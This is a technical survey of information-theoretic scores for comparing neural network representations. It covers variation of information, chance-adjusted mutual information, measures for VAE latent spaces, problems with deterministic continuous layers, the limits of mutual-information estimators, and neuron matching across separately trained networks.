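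Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, makes the case for bits by starting from properties that a distance between clusterings ought to have. Variation of information is the only distance that satisfies all five of these:

- The order of the two clusterings makes no difference.
- The distance from one big group to a separate group for every item is the sum of two parts, whichever clustering one passes through on the way.
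- The distance between two clusterings is the sum of their distances to the joint grouping, which separates whatever either of them separates.
- When groups split, the total distance is the sum of the distances within each group, weighted by the group's share of the items.
- The distance from one big group to K equal groups is log K.

Meilă shows that the last condition can be weakened to require only that this distance, h(K), never fall as K grows. The logarithm still follows, because the other conditions force h(KM) = h(K) + h(M) for all whole numbers K and M, and the only solutions that never fall are multiples of the logarithm. Since logarithms grow without limit, no score confined between 0 and 1 can have all of these properties.

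The information ratio stays within that range but lacks two of the properties. If a network's successive layers keep five bits, then three, then one, variation of information gives steps of 2 and 2 bits and a total of 4. One minus the information ratio gives steps of 0.4 and 0.67, which add up to 1.07, but a direct distance of 0.8 from the first layer to the last. The ratio also depends on parts of the grouping that have not changed. Suppose layer X separates two of the 32 inputs, layer Y merges them, and both layers group the other 30 in the same way. Variation of information is 1/16 of a bit however those 30 are grouped. The ratio is 0.9875 if both layers keep them distinct and 0.84 if both put them into a single group.

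Meilă thinks it is probably meaningless to look for a best criterion without a task in mind. Bounded scores are appealing, but they imply that clusterings become only negligibly more diverse as the number of groups grows, and they lose resolution when there are many groups. For networks, it makes sense to express the score as a fraction when layers differ greatly in entropy, and in bits when measuring how much one change to a network matters.

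### Agreement that arises by chance

None of these formulas corrects for the information that two unrelated groupings share by chance. Suppose that one layer divides four inputs into two groups of two, and another layer does the same at random. There are three ways to do this. One matches the first layer exactly and shares 1 bit with it, and the other two share nothing, so the average is 1/3 of a bit. The average falls to about 0.11 bits for eight inputs in two groups of four, and to about 0.02 bits for 32 inputs in two groups of 16.

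The average mutual information rises again with more groups. Suppose two layers each divide 32 inputs into 16 pairs, the second at random, so that each layer has an entropy of 4 bits. Each pair in the first layer has a 1/31 chance of also being a pair in the second, so the layers share 16/31 of a pair on average. Each shared pair lowers the joint entropy by 1/16 of a bit from its maximum of 5 bits. The average joint entropy is therefore 4.97 bits, and the average mutual information is 3.03 bits out of a possible 4.

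In a paper of 2009, Vinh, Epps and Bailey pointed out that this baseline is not constant and asked whether measures based on information need a correction for chance. Their adjusted mutual information is

AMI(X,Y) = (I(X;Y) − E) / (M − E),

where M is one of the usual denominators, such as the mean or the larger of the two entropies. E is the average mutual information over all ways of reassigning the inputs to groups of the same sizes. The score is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

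The correction changes the scores of both pairs at the start of this section. In pair B the layers keep bits 1–4 and bits 2–5, which makes 16 groups of two in each, so E = 3.03 and the adjusted score is (3 − 3.03)/(4 − 3.03), or −0.03. In pair A one layer keeps all 32 inputs distinct, so reassigning inputs doesn't change the mutual information. E is therefore 2, and the adjusted score is 0 with the larger entropy as M. If both layers keep all inputs distinct, the formula gives 0/0. The correction answers part of the main objection to mutual information, because two layers no longer get a perfect score merely for separating every input.

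The drawbacks are that adjusted mutual information is not a metric and that it depends on the number of inputs as well as on their probabilities. If we add five input bits that both layers in pair B ignore, there are 1,024 inputs in 16 groups of 64. Every entropy stays the same, but E drops to less than 0.2 bits and the adjusted score rises from −0.03 to about 0.74. The layers have three bits in common in both cases, but with 32 inputs, random groups of the same sizes would overlap about that much.

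Random groups may also be too weak a baseline for networks. Even an untrained layer tends to give similar inputs similar activations, so two layers can score above chance without any training.

A different error arises when the inputs are only a sample. Kraskov and Grassberger (2008), in *MIC*, note that replacing a probability by the observed frequency biases estimates of entropy, though better estimators largely avoid this. For example, two independent variables that each take 16 equally likely values have a joint entropy of 8 bits, but the estimate from 32 samples cannot exceed 5 bits, and the shortfall appears as mutual information. A better estimator is designed to recover the true value of zero, whereas the chance correction subtracts the mutual information that random groupings would give.

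The correction for chance has not settled which score to use. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) describe the best application for each adjusted measure as an open problem in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*. Jerdee and colleagues point to another bias, which comes from ignoring the information in the contingency table. This table records how many items each group in one clustering shares with each group in the other.

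### Encoders that output a distribution

All the normalised scores require finite entropies, which continuous variables do not have. Halving the bin width adds about one bit per dimension to a layer's entropy, while mutual information, if it is finite, approaches a fixed value. The information ratio of two continuous variables with finite mutual information therefore shrinks towards 0 as the bins get finer. Kraskov and colleagues found no principled way to choose the width, so they divided mutual information by either the two variables' total number of dimensions or the larger of their two dimensions.

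*Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* (Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett, 2024) uses another denominator for networks that are random by design. Its main example is the variational autoencoder, or VAE, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. For each input x, the encoder outputs a probability distribution p(u|x), usually a Gaussian with its own mean and spread in every dimension. The decoder is trained to reconstruct x from a point u drawn from that distribution. The possible points u make up the latent space.

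Such an encoder acts as a soft clustering, in which an input can belong partly to several groups, rather than to exactly one as in ordinary hard clustering. Here every point u of the latent space is a group, and p(u|x) is the degree to which input x belongs to it. Two inputs are fully distinguishable if their distributions do not overlap, partly distinguishable if they overlap in part, and merged if they are the same.

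The entropy of U no longer measures what the encoder conveys, because

H(U) = I(X;U) + H(U|X),

where X is now the input, and the last term is noise. In a hard clustering the noise term is zero. In a soft one it makes the usual denominators too large, so an encoder compared with itself would score less than 1. Murphy and colleagues therefore draw two points, U and U′, independently from the encoder's distribution for the same input, and use I(U;U′) in place of H(U). For two encoders U and V this gives

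NMI(U,V) = I(U;V) / √(I(U;U′) · I(V;V′)),

VI(U,V) = I(U;U′) + I(V;V′) − 2I(U;V).

NMI here means normalised mutual information, using the geometric mean. An encoder compared with itself scores 1 on NMI and 0 on VI. For hard clusterings, both formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

The new VI is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, a, b, c and d. Let U group them as {a, b} and {c, d}, and let W group them as {a, c} and {b, d}. U and W share no information, so VI(U,W) = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. For each input, let V be either its group in U or its group in W, chosen by a fair coin toss, together with a label for which grouping was used. V conveys 1 bit about the input, but two draws from V share only 0.5 bits because their coin tosses differ half the time. V also shares 0.5 bits with each of U and W, so VI(U,V) and VI(V,W) are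 both 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. These two distances add up to 1 bit, which is less than the 2 bits between U and W.

### Estimating the shared information

Mutual information between two latent spaces is hard to estimate directly. But the noise in one encoder is independent of the noise in the other once the input is fixed, which gives

I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) − I(X;U,V).

Every term on the right concerns information about the data, and these terms are easier to compute because the encoder's distributions are known. The slower of Murphy and colleagues' two methods is a Monte Carlo estimate. It draws an input x and then a point u from the encoder's distribution p(u|x), takes the logarithm of p(u|x)/p(u), and averages over many draws, where p(u) is the average of the encoder's distributions over the whole data set. With 60,000 to 200,000 draws, the standard error was about 0.01 bits or less.

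The faster method compares inputs two at a time. The Bhattacharyya coefficient of inputs i and j,

BCᵢⱼ = ∫ √(p(u|xᵢ) p(u|xⱼ)) du,

is 1 if their distributions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. A table of these coefficients for N inputs gives a lower bound:

I(X;U) ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂[(1/N) Σⱼ BCᵢⱼ].

In a hard clustering, every coefficient is 0 or 1, so the inner sum counts the members of a group and the bound equals the entropy of the grouping. Multiplying two encoders' tables entry by entry gives the table for the pair. After computing a table for each model, the experimenter no longer needs the models.

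Suppose that both encoders place the means of two inputs 2 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in U and 0.5 in V. The Bhattacharyya coefficients are 0.61 and 0.14, and their product is 0.08. The bound gives 0.32 bits for U, 0.82 for V and 0.89 for both together, so the estimate of I(U;V) is 0.25 bits. Squaring each coefficient to represent two draws from the same encoder gives 0.08 bits for I(U;U′) and 0.66 for I(V;V′). NMI is then 1.05, which is higher than the score of 1 that an encoder gets against itself. These estimates of shared information are not themselves bounds, because each subtracts one lower bound from the sum of two others.

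On a synthetic data set of 64 points, Murphy and colleagues found that the table method and the Monte Carlo method gave highly consistent results, and that the table method was about 100 times faster. However, the table method's estimates cannot exceed log₂ N bits for a sample of N images, or about 10 bits for 1,000 images. The researchers therefore used it for single dimensions, which convey only a few bits, and used the Monte Carlo method for whole latent spaces.

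### Shared information in trained generative models

The main experiment concerned disentanglement, which aims to make each latent dimension carry a separate property of the data, such as colour or position. For each combination of data set and training method, Murphy and colleagues took 50 models with different random starting weights. Each model had 10 latent dimensions, which gave 500 dimensions to compare in pairs. They discarded any dimension that carried less than 0.01 bits and sorted the rest into groups with high pairwise NMI.

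Most of the models were β-VAEs, in which a larger β, a setting in the training loss, puts more pressure on the encoder to discard information. Whether separately trained networks divided up information in the same way depended heavily on β. On dsprites, a set of simple generated shapes, little except a dimension for the shape's size recurred across models with β = 4, while dimensions for horizontal position, vertical position and size recurred across the 50 models with β = 16.

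The results were less expected for cars3d, a data set of car pictures. With β = 16, the β-VAEs repeatedly learned the same seven pieces of information, but these did not match the data set's three labelled properties. Three of the seven mixed the camera's position with features of the car. Two other training methods, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, produced recognisably similar pieces, but they separated window tint from car colour, which the β-VAEs combined. A test that only compared each dimension with the labels would have missed this agreement. With β = 1 or 2, the models shared fairly consistent amounts of information with the labelled properties, but their dimensions did not match from one model to another.

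Murphy and colleagues then compared whole latent spaces, five models at a time. On cars3d, most models kept nearly all of the almost 18,000 images distinct, which takes about 14 bits, so they agreed trivially. The new denominators do not prevent this saturation. The smallnorb data set, which contains photographs of toys, was more informative because no model kept more than about 80% of the information. There the β-VAEs stayed fairly consistent with one another even as a larger β made them discard much more. With the DIP-VAE-I method, changing a training setting strongly affected how well the models agreed but not how much information they kept. Agreement can therefore vary separately from the amount of information, which a score that only tracked entropy would not show.

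They also followed β-VAEs through training on three data sets. Agreement between models fell at about the time the amount of information rose sharply. The models then came to hold nearly the same information and continued to do so until training ended.

NMI and VI were not interchangeable. Across pairs of single dimensions, one barely changed over some ranges while the other varied widely. NMI was better at finding groups of similar dimensions. VI was more revealing for whole latent spaces, partly because NMI becomes very uncertain when a space holds little information, which brings NMI's denominator close to zero.

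A smaller experiment by Murphy and colleagues shows what happens without any normalisation. They trained simple β-VAEs on points around a circle, giving each model only a one-dimensional latent space, which cannot represent a circle without a break. They then adjusted a new two-dimensional space to be as similar as possible to a collection of these one-dimensional spaces. Maximising NMI or minimising VI recovered the circle more faithfully as the collection grew. Maximising raw mutual information scattered the points until none of their distributions overlapped, because a space that keeps every input distinct shares as much information as possible with any other space.

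## Deterministic layers with real-valued activations

The scores described so far can distinguish layers only if the layers map different inputs to the same activations or add noise. An ordinary trained network rarely does either, because it is deterministic and its activations are real numbers that are almost never exactly the same for two different inputs. The exact mutual information between a layer and the input is then either infinite or a constant that depends only on the data set, and it is typically the same for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

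### Continuous inputs

If a neuron's activation is uniform between 0 and 1 and we divide that range into bins of width 2⁻ᵏ, the activation is equally likely to fall into each of the 2ᵏ bins, so the binned activation has an entropy of k bits. The input determines the activation and therefore the bin, so the mutual information between the input and the binned activation is also k bits. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that the mutual information between continuous variables is the supremum over all possible binnings, the value that finer and finer bins approach. Since k has no upper limit, the mutual information between the input and the unbinned activation is infinite.

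*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that the information is also infinite for whole layers, for almost every choice of weights, if the activation function is tanh, the sigmoid or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) report a similar result for ordinary ReLU in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*.

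Layers of two different networks also share infinitely many bits once they are wide enough. Suppose that the input consists of D continuous numbers, that the layers have m and n neurons, and that each layer's activations spread through all of its dimensions. All m + n activations depend on the same D numbers, so if m + n is greater than D, at least one exact equation relates the two layers' activations, which makes their mutual information infinite. Narrower layers can share a finite amount. For example, if the inputs a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a neuron that outputs a and a neuron that outputs a + b share 0.72 bits.

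### Finite data sets

In practice an experimenter runs both networks on a finite set of inputs. If there are N of them, all equally likely, a layer that keeps them distinct carries the maximum of log₂ N bits, and nearly all layers do keep them distinct. Consider one neuron with weights w, a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, and two different inputs z and z′:

1. The neuron gives both inputs the same activation only if their weighted sums are equal.
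2. The bias cancels, so this requires w·(z − z′) = 0.
3. The weights that satisfy this equation form a plane through the origin. A plane has no volume, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution land on it with probability zero.
4. N inputs form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and that many planes still have no volume.

A single neuron therefore gives each of the N inputs a different output, and the same argument applies to each layer of a deep network in turn. A ReLU layer is a partial exception, because it maps two inputs to the same output if every neuron outputs zero on both.

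*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) studies a network that classifies 4,096 inputs of twelve numbers each. A layer could map any of about 8.4 million pairs of inputs to the same activations, but the argument implies that every hidden layer carries exactly 12 bits throughout training, even the last, which has three neurons. The information ratio between any two such layers is therefore 1, even if one comes from a trained network and the other from an untrained one. Kornblith and colleagues proved a counterpart of this result for wide layers and a narrower invariance class, that of linear maps.

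A reversible network removes the words "almost every" from the argument. One design, called Real NVP, splits a layer's activations into two halves, a and b, and outputs

(a, b·exp(s(a)) + t(a)),

where s and t can be any functions, including networks with random weights. The next layer receives a unchanged, so it could compute s(a) and t(a) again and recover b. With s = 0 and t(a) = 3a, for example, the pair (0.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 3.5), and subtracting 1.5 restores it. With t(a) = −7a the pair becomes (0.5, −1.5), and adding 3.5 restores it.

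A stack of reversible layers preserves all the information in its input, whatever its weights. A random stack can scramble a picture of a dog until no practical method could find the dog, yet its output has the same mutual information with the picture, and with the label "dog", as the output of a trained stack. This is because mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could recover, and such an observer could invert either stack to reconstruct the picture.

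### Why dividing by joint entropy does not help

With continuous activations, both parts of the information ratio can be infinite. One could compute the ratio with bins and then shrink the bins, but the limit only counts dimensions. Because each halving of the bin width adds about one bit per dimension, the ratio for two smooth layers that vary along p and q dimensions, and along r dimensions together, approaches

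(p + q − r) / r.

Let a, b, c and e be independent numbers in the input. For a layer that outputs (a, b) and a layer that outputs (b, c), the ratio approaches (2 + 2 − 3)/3 = 1/3. If the second layer outputs b + 0.001e instead of b, the joint number of dimensions rises to 4 and the ratio falls to 0, although the layers have barely changed.

Another option is differential entropy, the usual substitute for entropy when a variable has a probability density p:

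h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

It is finite for most densities, but it isn't a number of yes-or-no questions, and it changes under a bijection. Let g be a smooth bijection and J(x) its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives at x. The absolute value of the determinant of J(x) is the factor by which g stretches volume near x, and the density falls by the same factor:

p_new(g(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|.

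Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over x gives

h(g(X)) = h(X) + E[log₂ |det J(X)|].

An activation that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits. Multiplying the activation by 4 raises the entropy to 2 bits, and dividing the activation by 4 lowers the entropy to −2 bits.

Mutual information stays the same because the changes cancel in h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y). If g acts on X and another bijection acts on Y, their average log determinants are added once in the separate entropies and subtracted once in the joint entropy. Dividing by h(X,Y) makes the result depend on them again. Suppose that X is uniform between 0 and 1, and that Y is uniform over whichever half of that range contains X. The two neurons share exactly 1 bit, which identifies the half they are in. The table shows the effect of scaling up X's incoming weights and bias and scaling down its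 outgoing weights by the same factor, which leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged.

| X multiplied by | Mutual information | Joint differential entropy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Undefined |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The ratio can take almost any value, so a high or low score no longer indicates anything about agreement.

### Bins, noise and finite precision

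Researchers make the information finite by binning activations, adding noise, or relying on the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Each method loses most of the invariance to bijections and requires researchers to choose a setting.

| Repair | Setting | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bins of one fixed width | Width and starting point | Reordering neurons |
| A fixed number of bins across each neuron's range | Number of bins | Reordering, shifting or rescaling neurons |
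| Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron | Size of the noise | Reordering, rotation and shifts |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Number format | Reordering, and multiplying by a power of two within the format's range |

Suppose a neuron's activations on four equally likely inputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Bins of width 0.25 that start at 0 put the first two together and the last two together, so the neuron carries 1 bit. Multiplying the activations by four gives 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, which fall into four different bins and carry 2 bits. The information ratio relative to a layer that separates all four inputs rises from 1/2 to 1, even though the next layer could divide its weights by four and compute what it did before.

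Rotating the activations can also change which ones share a bin. In a layer with two neurons, the same bins separate the activations (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3), but a 45-degree rotation moves these points to (0.28, 0) and (0.42, 0), which share a bin.

Dividing each neuron's range into a fixed number of bins solves the problem of scale. Two bins between the lowest and highest activation give 1 bit both before and after multiplying by four. But a fifth input with an activation of 10 would widen the range and put the original four in a single bin.

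Adding noise to the activations, instead of binning them, makes two inputs gradually harder to distinguish as their activations get closer. If two equally likely inputs have activations two standard deviations of the noise apart, the noisy neuron carries about 0.49 bits. Doubling the activations without changing the noise raises this to 0.91 bits. Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation, so rotating the activations doesn't change the score, an invariance that binning lacks. Setting the size of the noise as a fraction of the layer's overall spread also makes the score invariant to uniform scaling, so it has the same invariances as CKA with inner products.

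Goldfeld and colleagues added such noise to every hidden neuron during both training and measurement, making it part of the network. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a network without noise made 50 errors on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave 51 errors, 0.2 gave 86, and 0.5 gave 2,200. Small amounts also left the learned representations similar to those of the noiseless network. They would ideally choose the best-performing noise level, but sometimes used more noise because their estimator then needs fewer samples, so the score depends partly on the computing power available.

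Real computers have finite precision, so they never handle continuous variables. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) therefore assumes a finite set of possible inputs, which keeps the mutual information finite and the paper's theoretical bounds meaningful. But the mutual information can still be the same for every network, because even a single 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, more than enough to give each input in most data sets a distinct value.

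Where rounding does give different inputs the same activation, the entropy depends on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh of anything above about 9 rounds to exactly 1, so weighted sums of 10 and 12 give the same activation, while in 64-bit arithmetic they give different ones. Converting a network from one format to the other can therefore change its entropy without noticeably affecting its output.

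Other repairs replace Shannon's definition, either by restricting the functions that an observer may use or by computing entropy from a kernel matrix. For example, *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a restricted decoder reconstructs a layer's input. This measure distinguished trained layers from random ones, but the direction of the difference depended on the architecture.

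### What binned estimates track

The best-known argument over bins concerns the information bottleneck. According to this theory, a good representation keeps the information about the correct label and discards the rest of the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount in their history, reported in 2017 that a small tanh network first gained information about the label and then, over a long second phase, lost information about the input. They linked this compression to the network's ability to handle new examples. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU and got similar accuracy without the compression.

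Both teams binned the activations to estimate mutual information. The tanh network was the one with 4,096 distinct inputs. Its hidden layers carry 12 bits about the input whatever the weights are, so the rise and fall in the plots could not have been a change in mutual information. When Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins, the curves approached a flat line at 12 bits.

Because the layers were deterministic, the curves simply showed the entropy of the binned activations. This entropy is high when activations spread over many bins and low when they fall into a few, so it measures how clustered the activations are.

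A single noisy tanh neuron shows how clustering arises in training. Goldfeld and colleagues gave it the inputs −3, −1 and 1 with one label and 3 with another. The weight started at zero, so all four activations coincided. As the weight grew, the activations moved apart and the information rose. Then the three activations with the same label approached the lower limit of tanh, and the information dipped twice as they merged. The neuron would carry 2 bits with four distinct activations, but it carries 0.81 bits when three of them have merged.

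In the larger network, the information in noisy layers and the entropy of their binned activations had different values but rose and fell together, and both followed the clustering visible in scatter plots. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, tight clusters did not form and the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it, which is evidence that a network doesn't need this compression to handle new examples.

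Information tracks clustering only for suitable noise levels and bin sizes. With large noise, activations of the same class overlap from the start, so tighter clustering barely lowers the information. In a layer with many neurons, even two bins per neuron can be too fine. Goldfeld and colleagues used one bin for negative and one for positive activations in an MNIST network, and the entropy of each hidden layer stayed close to the maximum for 10,000 images, about 13.3 bits, throughout training. A layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of bins, so almost every image gets its own. The clustering was visible in single neurons, whose binned entropy fell gradually during training, and in the distances between the activations of images of the same class.

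### A defect or a real property

One view of these results is that binning is a mistake because it conflates information with geometry and the answer depends on the bin width. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification* advises against estimating the information from data at all when the true value is infinite, since the estimate "reveals more about the estimator and the dataset" than about the information itself.

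The other view is that clustering is worth measuring, whatever it is called. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) treats it as the geometric side of compression and mentions a finding that binned information acts like weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Goldfeld and colleagues also call clustering the phenomenon of interest, and they consider binned measures useful for tracking it but not for estimating mutual information.

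If two activations differ by a billionth, the next layer needs weights of around a billion to separate them, and trained networks don't have weights that large. Information at that scale exists mathematically, but the network doesn't use it. This is a reason to coarse-grain the activations, but it doesn't determine the bin width, because the smallest difference that matters depends on the next layer's weights.

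Clustering also introduces a new form of saturation when comparing networks. If two networks classify ten equally common digits perfectly, and the bins in their final hidden layers are just coarse enough to give each digit its own bin, the layers share log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and have an information ratio of 1. Any other perfect classifier with such clusters would get the same score, however it produced them. The ratio then reflects only that the labels agree, just as with very fine bins it reflects only that the inputs differ. A useful score requires a bin size between these extremes, but the definition of mutual information does not specify which one to use.

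John Wentworth, who mentored the five-bit experiment, has replied to the general complaint about deterministic networks that one must first specify which two variables the mutual information is between and what it is conditioned on. In his examples, the information between an image model's random starting values and its output is trivial once the weights and the prompt are given, because the network is deterministic. The information between two particular activations inside an image network is not trivial if the random values remain unknown. The information between a network's outputs on two different prompts is also not trivial if the weights are unknown, but computing it would mean averaging over many training runs.

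To compare two networks, we measure the mutual information between a layer of one and a layer of the other, given both sets of weights, with the input left random. Asking Wentworth's question doesn't change the result for wide layers, which still share infinitely many bits for the reason given earlier. It is useful for single neurons, whose mutual information can be finite if the inputs are continuous, but the result depends on what the data set represents. If the N inputs are the whole population, two tanh neurons almost always share log₂ N bits. If the inputs are a sample from a continuous distribution, the neurons may share a finite and informative amount, which the experimenter has to estimate.

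### Estimating mutual information from samples

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on what any estimator can guarantee. Suppose that a method takes N samples and returns a number that, with 99% probability, does not exceed the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. Then for N of at least 50, with probability at least 96%, the number is no larger than

2 ln N + 5,

measured in nats, the unit that comes from natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For 10,000 samples the ceiling is about 34 bits, and for a million it is 47. To guarantee 100 bits, a method would need around 90 trillion samples.

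The proof relies on samples that look alike but come from very different distributions. A thousand samples from a continuous variable are all different, and a thousand samples from a list of 100 million equally likely values almost always are too. The entropy of the list is only 26.6 bits, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A method that never overestimates the information in the list therefore cannot give more than 26.6 bits for the continuous variable either, because the samples cannot be used to distinguish the two.

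*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that a reliable lower bound therefore needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that far fewer samples were enough for MINE, a popular method that trains a neural network to maximise a lower bound.

The theorem doesn't rule out good estimates that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos proposed estimating h(X) and h(X|Y) separately and subtracting the second from the first. Each estimate is an upper bound on its entropy, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, and the ceiling does not apply.

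Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, estimate mutual information as h(X) minus h(X|Y), using invertible networks that turn the data into a Gaussian variable. The log determinant, which is a problem for the information ratio, is needed here to convert the Gaussian density back to the density of the data. One network estimates both entropies. It gives h(X|Y) with all its connections on, and h(X) when some are switched off so that its output doesn't depend on Y. Sharing the network is meant to make the errors in the two estimates cancel.

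Ni and Lotz tested their estimator on correlated Gaussian variables with 20, 50 or 100 dimensions, for which a formula gives the exact mutual information. They then cubed every coordinate of Y, which leaves the mutual information unchanged because cubing is a bijection. Methods that learn to tell true pairs from mismatched ones tended to underestimate the mutual information in both cases. The new estimator did not have this bias on the Gaussian data, but it underestimated on the cubed data, by more when the true value was higher. The original version of the subtraction method did well on the Gaussian data but had a large bias after cubing. Ni and Lotz acknowledge that their estimator does best on data based on Gaussians and that small data sets need care.

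In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict mutual information directly from a set of samples. They generated 625,000 training data sets by applying invertible transformations to simple distributions with known mutual information, which makes the data more complicated without changing the mutual information. The data sets had 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions, with true values between 0 and 40. The table compares MIST's mean squared error with that of KSG, a standard method based on distances between nearest neighbours.

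| Test data | Samples | MIST | KSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of distributions seen in training | 10–100 | 3.1 | 30 |
| Families seen in training | 300–500 | 0.28 | 27 |
| New families | 10–100 | 8.0 | 37 |
| New families | 300–500 | 8.8 | 43 |

On new families the root-mean-square error is still about 3, and more samples did not reduce it. These families came from the same generator as the training data, so the error could be larger on a real network's activations. For data with more dimensions, Gritsai and colleagues recommend first projecting to fewer than 32 dimensions. Projecting a layer with hundreds of neurons would lose information, and someone would have to choose the projection.

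MIST also failed a consistency test based on the rule that processing a variable cannot add information. This is a serious weakness for comparing layers, because each layer in a plain feedforward network is computed from the one before. With an estimator that violates the rule, a later layer could appear to regain information that an earlier one lost.

The experiments with cubed data show that an estimate of mutual information can change under a bijection even though the true value does not. A better estimator reduces this error when the true value is finite, as it can be for single neurons or noisy layers, but it cannot help with wide deterministic layers, where the true value is infinite. MIST's predictions are limited to the range of values in its training data, so it would still return a finite number for two such layers.

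## Matching single neurons by mutual information

The mutual information between two wide deterministic layers is either infinite or depends only on the data set, but between two single neurons it can be finite, and a histogram can estimate it. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues used such estimates to check whether separately trained networks contain the same neurons. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), they were apparently the first to ask directly whether independently trained networks learn the same representations.

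### The Convergent Learning experiment

Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four had the same architecture, a slightly modified version of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, but started from different random weights. Their accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. Li and colleagues sampled the activation of each convolutional neuron at a random position in a random image.

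They began with correlation. For the 96 neurons of the first layer, a within-network matrix of 96 by 96 entries shows how strongly each neuron correlates with the others in its own network. A between-network matrix does the same for every neuron of one network and every neuron of another. They looked for partners in this second matrix in two ways:

- Semi-matching gives each neuron of the first network its most similar neuron in the second, even if several neurons end up with the same partner.
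- One-to-one matching uses every neuron in both networks exactly once and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation.

The two methods agreed on most first-layer neurons. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent human faces while the other uses five, which would leave the sixth paired with an almost unrelated neuron.

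Correlation can miss nonlinear dependence, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ), the mutual information between neuron i of one network and neuron j of the other. They estimated the probabilities from 60,000 random samples, using bins that each held 5% of a neuron's activations and an extra bin for everything up to 10⁻⁶, because many activations are at or near zero. The results were qualitatively the same, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer did not change. They concluded that correlation was an adequate measure of similarity between two neurons.

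For this check, they showed only the eight best and eight worst pairs by mutual information, and only for the first two layers. Ranking pairs by mutual information also favours neurons that are often active. With these bins, a neuron that is active on half of the samples has an entropy of 2.66 bits, while one that is active on 5% has only 0.29 bits. A perfect match between two rarely active neurons would therefore rank below a loose match between two often active ones, whereas correlation would give the perfect match a score of 1.

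### Matched neurons and whole layers

Good matches became scarce deeper in the network. The share of neurons with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

A neuron without a match may still carry information that the other network spreads over several neurons. Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict one network's activations from the other's, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. The map used an average of 4.7 neurons to predict each neuron in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons in the two networks span similar spaces, although the individual neurons differ. Predictions for the third to fifth layers were poor even without the penalty, and they did not fully understand why.

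The agreement between correlation and mutual information concerns pairs of neurons. Adding up the mutual information of matched pairs can give more or less than the mutual information between the layers. Let a and b be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. If both layers consist of two copies of a, the matched pairs add up to 2 bits, but the layers share only 1 bit. If one layer consists of a and b and the other has a single neuron that outputs the product ab, every pair shares 0 bits, but the layers share 1 bit.

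Semi-matching also tends to make a wide layer look similar to every other layer. Khosla and Williams (2023) describe this weakness for correlation in *Soft Matching Distance*, and it also occurs with mutual information. For example, a layer that contains only a and a layer that contains only b share nothing, yet each matches perfectly to a layer that contains both. Khosla and Williams instead split a neuron's weight among several partners when the layers differ in width. The resulting distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Using it, they found that individual neurons' responses recur across networks more than chance would predict, even in deep layers.

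More recent studies also match single neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scores each neuron by its highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other system, and reports that more interpretable neurons tend to have closer counterparts in image models, language models and the visual cortex of two macaques. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour. But close counterparts can be rare. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* cites a 2024 comparison of five separately trained copies of the language model GPT-2, in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for being universal.

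### Invariance to changes in single neurons

The invariance class of neuron-wise mutual information follows from the result for whole layers:

1. Apply a bijection fᵢ to each neuron of one network and a bijection gⱼ to each neuron of the other. Each pair keeps its mutual information, so I(fᵢ(Xᵢ);gⱼ(Yⱼ)) = I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ).
2. The between-network matrix therefore stays the same.
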